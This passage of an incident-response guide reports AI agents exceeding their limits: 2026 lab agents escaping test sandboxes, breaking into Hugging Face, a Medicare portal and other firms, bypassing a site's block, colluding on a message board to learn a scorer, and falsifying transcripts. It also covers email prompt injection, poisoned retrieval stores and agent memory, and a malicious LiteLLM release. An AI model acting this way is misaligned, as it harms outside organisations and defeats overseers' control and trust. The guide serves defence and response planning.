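The customers whose claims were in the files probably most need to know. For the confirmed leaks, the outgoing requests contain the stolen text. For the uncertain sessions, the lead has to ask instead what an attacker could have reached from the session, as Meghnagi and colleagues recommend. The retrieval records list the documents for each one. The activity records that Microsoft's *Reconstructing AI activity in investigations* describes would be enough to find the 340 sessions but not to establish what left the company.

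The lead also has to search back to the first copy of the message, because the attack may have begun long before Monday's alert. Meghnagi and colleagues give the example of a company that discovers an injection has been working for three weeks. They also warn that a commercial model used to analyse the logs may refuse to read hostile text because its safeguards treat the text as a harmful request. A company should therefore have another model ready in an isolated environment.

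Over the next two weeks, developers replace the emergency block with a permanent rule in ordinary code that lets the assistant contact only approved addresses. Testers try to get data out by other routes, including images, and send new versions of the email. The CISO approves the assistant's full return once the testers have failed to get data out by any route they know and the SOC has watched an agreed number of sessions without seeing an unapproved request.

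Meghnagi and colleagues identify at least four natural owners for an AI incident: the SOC, the AI platform team, the application owner and the privacy or legal office. This response also needed the mail administrator, who may not have known that the assistant kept its own index of everyone's email.

### False entries in a retrieval store or memory

A wholesaler's finance staff use an assistant that uses company documents to answer questions. On Tuesday at 14:05, a clerk notices that the bank account number the assistant gave for a paper supplier doesn't match the one in the contract.

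At 14:15 the AI security lead opens the log for that answer, which lists the documents the assistant retrieved. The number came from a "supplier update" that someone uploaded 12 days earlier through a contractor's account.

The commander declares an incident at 14:25 and immediately tells finance to stop making payments based on the assistant's answers. This is the most urgent step because the money leaves through the bank, not the assistant. At 14:35 the on-call engineer copies the index, then quarantines all 46 documents from the contractor's account. Removing only the document with the false number would be less disruptive, but the others could contain unnoticed errors. The identity team suspends the account at 14:40.

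CoSAI has three sample playbooks for this kind of incident, each named after an attack that researchers have demonstrated. Poison-RAG covers retrieval stores, MINJA covers an agent's memory, and AgentPoison covers both. All three playbooks follow nearly the same order. Software flags a suspicious entry, isolates it and alerts the responsible team. People then review the entry, delete or correct it, refresh the index or memory, and log the incident.

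The wholesaler would have to change the three playbooks in two ways. Each starts with an automatic detector and ends if the detector finds nothing, but here the clerk found the fault. They also lack a step for tracing answers that have already used a false entry. This step is easy to add, because CoSAI's general triage advice calls for identifying the affected users and data, but a team that followed only the playbook would clean the index and leave the false payments uncorrected.

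The AI security lead searches the logs for every answer for which the system retrieved any of the 46 documents, and finds 212 answers to 58 employees. The model may not have used every document retrieved, so she searches those answers for the false account number. It appears in 19 of them, and finance finds that three led to payments. At 15:30 the company asks its bank to recall the money.

She also searches the rest of the company's documents for the number and finds that an employee had pasted one of the assistant's answers into a guide for new staff. The assistant had since indexed the guide, so it would have kept giving the false number even after the contractor's documents were gone. An exact number is easy to search for, but if the false entry had been a misleading description of the refund rules, someone from finance would have had to read all 212 answers.

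The backup is the next danger, because last night's copy contains the same false document. Under an ordinary runbook for damaged data, the engineer would restore that copy because it is the most recent. A company that kept only seven days of copies would have no clean one. The wholesaler keeps 30, so the engineer restores a copy from the night before the first upload. Each department then checks its own documents added since that night before the engineer puts them back and builds a new index from the checked documents.

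CoSAI's account of the Poison-RAG research is a reason to check documents' tags as well as their text. Tags are short labels that help a system decide what to retrieve, and the researchers manipulated a recommendation system by changing only the tags on its items. They found it easier to hide popular items than to promote obscure ones. At the wholesaler, a false tag could keep the correct supplier contract out of the assistant's results even if nobody had changed the contract's text.

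An agent's memory takes more work to trace because the agent writes the entries itself, so there may be no upload to look for. The MINJA playbook has responders cut off access to the affected part of the memory, take a snapshot and compare the suspicious entries with earlier harmless ones. Responders would then need a search that the playbook doesn't include:

1. Find the session that created the false entry, and any other entries from the same user.
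2. Find every later session that retrieved one of those entries.
3. Check whether the agent saved new entries during those sessions.
4. Repeat the search with the new entries until no more turn up.

Suppose the search starts with 4 false entries, which the agent used in 30 later sessions. In those sessions it saved 6 more entries based on the false ones. It then used those 6 in another 9 sessions, where it saved nothing. Responders who deleted only the original 4 would leave the other 6 in place and miss the 9 sessions. If the log doesn't link each entry to the session that created it, they may have to reset the memory to an earlier date and lose everything the agent has stored since.

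Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to show whether the clean-up worked. According to CoSAI's summary of the AgentPoison research, a hidden trigger in a request made agents retrieve poisoned entries at least 82% of the time, and the attack fully succeeded at least 63% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1%, so a test of a hundred such requests would probably not have revealed the attack.

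The wholesaler's return test starts by searching the index and any stored memory for the false account number, which should no longer appear. Testers then repeat the clerk's question in many wordings and check which document each answer came from. The lasting fix is to have ordinary code look up account numbers in the supplier database, so that no document can change them. The finance department can close the incident once it has checked every payment from the 12 days and the new lookup has worked for a full monthly payment run.

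### A public assistant gives dangerous advice

A pharmacy chain's public assistant handles 40,000 conversations a day. On Thursday at 10:00, the product team updates the assistant's documents. The new version puts adult and child doses of some medicines in the same passage. As a result, with no attacker involved, the assistant sometimes gives parents the adult dose when they ask about a child.

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
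|---|---|---|
| Saturday 18:40 | Customer service agent | Receives a second complaint about a child's dose and calls the incident commander |
| 18:50 | On-call pharmacist | Reads both conversations and confirms that the advice is dangerous |
| 18:55 | Incident commander | Declares a critical incident |
| 19:05 | On-call engineer | Saves the current documents, instructions and model version, then replaces all answers about medicines with a fixed message and a pharmacist's phone number |
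| 19:30 | SOC analyst | Looks for tampering with the documents or settings, and finds none |
| 20:00 | Communications manager | Publishes a warning on the website and in the chat window |
| 20:00 to 02:00 | Eight pharmacists | Read the conversations about children's medicines and contact the families they can identify |

An analyst following an ordinary security runbook would have looked for an intruder, found none and closed the ticket. At best, the complaint would have gone into the product team's queue and stayed unread until Monday. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, sorts AI incidents into attacks on the AI, misuse of AI or data, and failures of the AI itself. The problem with the pharmacy's assistant is a failure, so a plan written only for attacks would leave the incident without an owner.

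The pharmacy uses the same duty commander as for a security breach, because someone must still declare the incident, call in the engineer and settle disputes. The commander can't judge a dose, so the on-call pharmacist decides how dangerous the advice is. The SOC rules out tampering and then leaves the response to the others. The head of pharmacy services, rather than the CISO, approves restoring answers about medicines.

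The commander considered restoring Wednesday's documents, which would have taken ten minutes. Turning off every answer about medicines was safer, because nobody had tested whether the assistant gave the right doses with those documents either. Customers could still ask about opening hours and orders.

The assistant held about 95,000 conversations between the update and the shutdown, of which about 2,850 (3%) concerned children's medicines. The eight pharmacists first read a random sample of 200 of these, which takes about 25 minutes at a minute per conversation, and find dangerous advice in 14. This suggests about 200 cases in all, with a plausible range of 100 to 300, and the commander uses the estimate to work out how many people will have to make calls. Because children are at risk and the sample doesn't identify the other families, the pharmacists have to read all 2,850 conversations,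 which takes about six hours.

Many users of a public assistant are anonymous, so the company can't phone all of them. The warning in the chat window may reach some who return. Microsoft recommends that incident messages state what the company knows, what it suspects and what it is doing about each. For the pharmacy, this means naming the medicines and dates at once and telling parents whom to call, even though nobody has confirmed the cause.

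The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives some idea of what a company may owe for a chatbot's wrong answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page of the airline's website with the opposite rule.

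Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days and later sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. A representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund. Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

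OWASP describes the chatbot's answer as a hallucination, but Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the chatbot may have been following a script. The tribunal's reasoning would be the same either way, since it saw no difference between a chatbot and a fixed web page. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case, so courts elsewhere needn't follow it. A claim about an injured child would raise other questions and probably involve much larger sums.

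The pharmacy can still learn from the case. The customer was able to show the chatbot's exact words, so the pharmacy should keep its own copies of what people saw. Telling users to check the leaflet may not protect the pharmacy, since a link to the correct rule didn't protect Air Canada. A promise to update the assistant deals only with future customers, so someone also has to look for the people who have already received the wrong answer. The general counsel should decide early what the company will offer them.

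Before the medicine answers return, the product team has ordinary code take doses from a pharmacist-approved table, and a separate check blocks any answer with a dose that isn't in the table for that medicine and age. Repeated testing alone isn't enough, because even after 3,000 clean tests the failure rate could be about 0.1%. The assistant answers around 1,200 questions a day about children's medicines, so that rate could mean a dangerous answer every day. The answers can return when testers have checked every entry in the table. The incident can close when the pharmacists have finished contacting families and have read an agreed number of new conversations without finding a wrong dose.

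### A supplier's component turns out to be malicious

LiteLLM is a free library that applications use to send requests to models from different suppliers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and access keys. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index where Python programmers get packages, traces the attack to an access token exposed when Trivy, a security scanner, was compromised.

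The malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users and their automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The first report reached PyPI after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched whatever version was newest. There may have been fewer victims than downloads, because an automated system may install the same package many times a day.

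Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the infected part of the library. In version 1.82.8, installing the package was enough. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, warned a security mailing list that the malicious file in that version ran every time Python started. A company that had installed the library but never used it could still have lost its keys.

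Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* reports that a bug in the attackers' malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machine. People first noticed the attack as a crash, and the usual response to a crash is to restart the machine.

A fictional company whose build server (the machine that assembles its software) installed version 1.82.8 that morning might respond as follows, in UTC:

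- **11:10:** The build server crashes. The on-call engineer disconnects it from the network and copies its disk before anyone restarts it.
- **12:30:** A product security engineer reads a report of the attack and searches every machine's installation records for the two versions. They turn up on the build server and two laptops.
- **12:40:** The commander declares an incident and stops all automatic installations.
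- **12:50:** The identity team lists every key the three machines could read and starts to revoke them from an unaffected machine, beginning with those that control the company's cloud account.
- **14:00 to 18:00:** The SOC checks whether anyone has used the old keys since the malware arrived.
- **Wednesday:** Engineers rebuild the three machines from scratch, with a version of LiteLLM from before the attack.

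The commander's hardest choice, at 12:50, is whether to immediately revoke one of the stolen keys, which connects the company's assistant to its model. Revoking it would take the assistant offline for about an hour, until the engineers can install a new key. Waiting for the new key would avoid the interruption, but a thief could use the old one in the meantime, so the commander revokes it immediately.

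Responders following an ordinary runbook might restart the build server, which could destroy evidence, and the malware would run again as soon as Python started. An investigator's tool could also trigger it by using Python on the infected machine. Later, someone might replace the package with a clean version and close the ticket, as they would for an ordinary flaw, but the thief would still have the keys. Trend Micro advised deleting the package, assuming that someone else had the keys and replacing them immediately.

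Responders also need more than one source of news. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers used automated accounts to flood the public discussion of the theft, then used stolen maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". A company that relied on that discussion might have thought the report was a false alarm. Coopersmith's warning was reliable but came hours after PyPI had removed the danger, so readers could use it only to look for damage.

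PyPI recommends two precautions that would have helped. A lock file records the exact version and hash of each package, so the build server won't install a new release until someone changes the file. A plain list of versions without hashes is not enough. A "dependency cooldown" makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old, which is far longer than these versions were available. It works partly because other people scan or install new releases sooner and report what they find. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to let those through.

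The incident can be closed without access to a model once the old keys no longer work, the SOC has accounted for every use of them since the infection, and the rebuilt machines contain only packages whose hashes match the lock file.

### A supplier changes its model without notice

A hosted model can also change while the company's own software stays the same. Suppose a travel agency sends its model the same 200 test questions every morning, as OWASP suggests. It usually gets about 6 wrong answers, but on Wednesday at 07:00 it gets 31.

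The agency needs to have set its alarm level carefully. With an average of 6 wrong answers a morning, an alarm set at 10 would go off by chance on about 8% of mornings, or roughly every two weeks, and staff would soon ignore it. An alarm set at 13 would go off by chance only about three times a year. Thirty-one wrong answers is far above either level.

At 07:10 the AI security lead confirms that the agency's own code, instructions and documents haven't changed, and calls the commander. Under an ordinary runbook, the response might end there because nothing seems broken. The supplier's status page shows no fault, the agency's software is working and every request gets a reply.

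By 07:30 the engineer has saved the test answers, the model version named in each reply and the request numbers that the supplier will need for its investigation. If the supplier still offers the earlier version, the engineer can switch back to it. If not, the agency can move to another supplier's model that it has already tested, or keep the changed model and have staff approve each reply. In this case the supplier no longer offers the earlier version and the agency has no tested substitute, so at 07:45 the commander chooses staff approval and removes the assistant's permission to change bookings.

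The supplier replies at 11:00 that it updated the model overnight. The agency can compare the new model's answers with the old ones only because it saved them. It can't assume that the new model resists hostile text as well as the old one did. Before the assistant works without staff approval again, the new model has to pass the 200 questions, and testers have to attack the whole system again. If it fails, the agency can rewrite the assistant's instructions, keep the staff approval or change supplier.

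### First actions, evidence and return tests

| Incident | First action | Evidence most easily lost | Return test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaks files | Block its requests to outside addresses | Network records that show which sessions leaked | Data can't leave by any route the testers know, and new versions of the email fail |
| False entry in a store or memory | Stop people from acting on the affected answers | The index or memory as it was before the clean-up | No copy of the entry remains, and answers come from approved records |
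| Dangerous public advice | Replace the affected answers with a fixed message | The exact words users saw, and the versions that produced them | Every approved answer is correct, and ordinary code blocks the rest |
| Malicious component | Disconnect the infected machines, then revoke every key they could read | The disk of a machine that someone restarts or rebuilds | The old keys fail, and every package matches its recorded hash |
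| Changed model | Return to the earlier version, or have staff approve each reply | The old model's answers | The new model passes the same questions, and the whole system withstands new attacks |

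## What if the organisation's own AI agent attacks someone else?

An agent that can reach the internet may break into another organisation's computers while trying to finish a task. Agents that AI laboratories were training or testing did this several times in 2026.

Much of an ordinary runbook doesn't fit this case because it assumes the company is the one being attacked. The SOC looks for an intruder coming in, but the suspicious traffic is going out. The company can't cancel the victim's stolen passwords or count the records its agent read on the victim's server. The runbook template makes telling outsiders the sixth step, after containment and counting, yet only the victim can fix the weakness the agent used. The company may first learn of the attack from the victim, who may not know whose agent it was.

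### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works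 for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so most of this timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to a security test and advise that the test needn't stop |
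| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
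| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage |

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

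Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board. But the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. Evidently nobody had made sure the people deciding whether to restart the tests knew about it.

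The two companies identified the attacker by comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. If the companies had exchanged such details on 17 July, they might have made the connection before agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

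Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped every job that used a model from the research model's family, but they found another version still running on 29 July. A company can't be sure it has stopped an agent unless its inventory includes every copy of the model.

Investigators should also compare an agent's transcript with network records the agent can't alter. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts by making one command look like another. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, but the two statements may concern different records.

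### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent requested information from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked some requests, the agent got round the block and read internal files.

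TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its agents' past activity. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the other 30 to "validating and investigating the facts".

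The warning then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay using documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's security staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

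The wording of OpenAI's email may have contributed to the delay. The email described a "security vulnerability", then explained that OpenAI's model had used it to read files and create a small test file. The agency's CISO told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and staff first checked whether it was real. An opening line such as "our agent entered your server on 18 June" would have been harder to mistake for a routine vulnerability report.

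Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the government hadn't noticed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why.

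Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. The incidents probably vary in seriousness, but a company that has to notify that many organisations needs a set procedure.

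### Anthropic's tests and other cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

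An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies they did. The models were taking part in an exercise in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information:

- In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
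- In another run, the model published a malicious software package on PyPI. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
- In the remaining run, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and halted all its security tests that day. It had identified all three incidents by Friday and began notifying the victims on Monday. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The malicious package shows that an agent can harm organisations nobody chose as targets. Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the technical details, a sensible step when a company can't identify everyone affected.

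The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. One of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a more secure sandbox wouldn't have prevented those actions.

The evidence of a case at Google is weaker. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, Google's Gemini reached the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. The article doesn't name the companies or say how anyone found out, and the story is similar enough to Anthropic's that it could be a mix-up.

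| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| Did the victim notice? | Yes | No | No, for the two that Anthropic had reached |
| Laboratory learns its agent was responsible | 20 July | 11 August | 24 July |
| Laboratory tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September | From 27 July |
| Days from learning to telling | 0 | 30 | 3 |
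| Public learns of the laboratory's role | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |

Only Hugging Face is known to have detected its intruder. A laboratory therefore has to search its own records, because it will miss some attacks if it waits for complaints.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August, says that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and that it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

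OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this kind of training or in a test. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers.

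Under the new rule, staff no longer need to prove that an agent is dangerous before they stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced the alert to real activity by its agents. If the rule had been in force and had covered that kind of alert, they would have had to pause the test then, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Allowing 30 minutes to send the page and another 30 to check it, they would have paused the tests by 13:03, before the agents stole access tokens at 14:43 and went on to read 956 secrets from a company store. But responders can meet that kind of deadline only if they can quickly tell which run caused the alert, so OpenAI is building tools that find and halt tests by type.

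OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this attack, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different attack.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both kinds of test and most of the training had restarted by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had added a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

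Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of an effort that began in April, before the company knew about the break-ins. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, but Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Even a very large investment in security can miss test environments if nobody is responsible for them.

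### Who should own the difficult decisions

The SOC should watch traffic leaving test environments as closely as traffic leaving production systems. Each test also needs a researcher on call who can explain what the agents are supposed to be doing. Researchers who notice something odd, as OpenAI's did in May, should report it to the SOC. Nobody should decide whether to dismiss an alert that would interrupt their own work. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about faulty training environments.

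**Who may stop or restart a run?** As with a deployed agent, anyone on duty should be able to pause a test or training run, but only a senior person should approve the restart. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on both. Restarts need particular care. In July, agents were back on the internet a day after tests resumed, because responders had closed the route they knew about but agents soon found others. Later that month, agents using a different model regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Whoever approves a restart should therefore ask whether responders have removed everything the agents left.

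**Who is responsible when a contractor sets up the test?** The laboratory should be accountable for its own model, even if a contractor sets up the test, because the laboratory decides to run the model without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Before each test, someone from the laboratory should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

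Anthropic now asks outside testers to do this kind of check before every evaluation. It also wants them to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim that there is no access may be wrong. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

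**Who calls the victim?** The incident commander should call the victim's security staff, and the general counsel should follow with the formal notice. A month is too long to wait if the weakness is still open, though a lawyer may reasonably want to establish the facts before the company admits anything. The first call is part of containment because it lets the victim replace passwords and close the route the agent used. It can also help the company find out what its agent did, as OpenAI's contact with Hugging Face showed.

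### Runbook steps for notifying a victim

These steps put the call much earlier than the general template does:

| Step | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause the run and cut the agent's outside connections | SOC analyst on duty | A test request to an outside address fails, and no other copy is running |
| 2. Save the transcripts, network records and anything the agent stored | SOC analyst | At least one record comes from a system the agent couldn't alter |
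| 3. List the outside systems the agent reached | AI security lead | Each has a named owner, or the list marks it as unknown |
| 4. Call each victim's security staff the same day | Incident commander | A named person confirms that they understand an intrusion took place |
| 5. Send the written notice and tell any authority that needs to know | General counsel | The log shows who received it and when |
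| 6. Compare evidence with the victim | AI security lead | Both sides have checked the same times, addresses and accounts |
| 7. Find and secure any copies of the victim's data | AI security lead | No public copy remains, and the victim has agreed what happens to the rest |
| 8. Search earlier runs for similar behaviour | AI security lead | The search covers every model and outside tester involved |
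| 9. Update the victim on agreed dates | Incident commander | The victim has no open questions |
| 10. Approve the restart | CISO | Someone outside the research team has tried to get out of the repaired environment |

If nobody answers in step 4, the commander should try the national cybersecurity agency or the platform that hosts the victim's system. An email to a general inbox doesn't complete the step. Legal deadlines may also apply, but the victim needs the warning even if no law requires it.

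The first message can be short. Using the facts of the Medicare case, it might have read:

> On 18 June an AI agent that we operate entered your statistics server without permission. It read internal files and created a small test file. We have found no sign that it opened personal records, but we are still checking. We have kept its logs and can share them today. Please call this number, which someone answers at any hour.

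OpenAI could probably have sent most of this in August. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company now notifies those affected immediately and sends regular updates (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

Nobody should use the agent's access to go back into the victim's system and see what the agent took. That would be a second intrusion and could damage the evidence. Agents in the Hugging Face attack moved private data to public pages, so in step 7, staff should preserve a copy of any stolen data on a public site before removing it.

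After a serious attack, the company may also want an independent investigation. METR argues that investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. METR also suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. A laboratory should decide in advance who can grant this access, because responders won't have time to arrange it during an incident.

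### What applies to a company that only deploys agents

A company that rents its model has no training runs to stop, and its agents are less likely to behave like this. In OpenAI's early experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products reduced attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is OpenAI's own figure, from one kind of test. Some risk can remain when an agent does a lot of work. For example, if an agent without these safeguards attacked outside infrastructure in 1 of every 100 difficult tasks, an agent with them might do so in 1 of 10,000. A company that gave it 2,000 such tasks a day would then have an incident about every five days.

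The Medicare case is the most relevant to deployers because the agent was doing ordinary research when a website blocked its request. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to collect prices from suppliers' websites. One site blocks the agent, which then finds an unprotected administration page and reads other customers' discounts. The supplier sees the manufacturer's IP address in its logs and calls to ask what is going on.

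To answer, the manufacturer needs records that link each outgoing request to a specific agent and task. It also needs a security contact that outsiders can find and that someone checks at weekends, and its switchboard staff should know to pass such a call to the SOC. A list of approved addresses, like the one for the insurance company's assistant, wouldn't have prevented this break-in because the supplier's site would have been on it, so ordinary code should also stop the task after a site refuses access.

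The manufacturer chose the agent's task and has the records, so it should call the victim itself, even if it thinks the model is at fault. If the agent runs on the AI supplier's machines, the victim's logs may show only the supplier's address, and the victim may complain to the supplier instead. The contract should therefore require the supplier to pass on any complaint at once, as well as provide access to logs.

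## Which laws and standards require a named owner or a report by a deadline?

None of the main laws and standards on AI security requires a company to set up a separate AI security team. Several require it to decide who is responsible, and others set deadlines, from 24 hours to 15 days, for reporting an incident to the authorities. Most frontier AI rules apply only to developers of the most capable models. An ordinary deployer in the EU mainly has to follow general rules on personal data and network security.

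### Who has to be responsible

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has the most detailed rules on ownership. It concerns "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Developers who sign the Code divide responsibility for that risk into four parts:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages the risk.
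- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risk and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks this work. That person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

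The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This division of responsibilities counts as sufficient, but the company may divide them another way.

A CISO in top management could do the monitoring. Ownership is more awkward because the head of research, who is responsible for incident response, may also have the most to lose from stopping a training run. This conflict of interest is smaller if anyone on duty can pause a run.

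Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

The UK government published a voluntary code, the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI built on it, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports. The resulting standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), applies to organisations of any size, but not to academics whose systems are only for research. It assigns duties to developers, to "system operators" (roughly, deployers) and to "data custodians", who control the data a system uses. A company can have all three roles,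 and the standard doesn't require it to name a person for any of them.

ETSI's AI security standard describes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and calls for AI content in a company's existing security training. It also requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for their AI systems. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The standard is voluntary for companies unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

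According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), organisations that already use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework should find its Cyber AI Profile familiar. Following that framework involves establishing and communicating security roles, responsibilities and authorities, which organisations can do without a new team. The profile isn't final. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, but in mid-November the project page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile's name on that page is now the Cyber SI Profile (SI stands for "super intelligence"), so a search for the old name may miss updates.

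ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and companies can get certified to it. To comply, top management has to assign responsibilities and authorities, but can put them in any department. The standard covers AI management in general, so a customer who sees the certificate still has to ask who tests the system for prompt injection.

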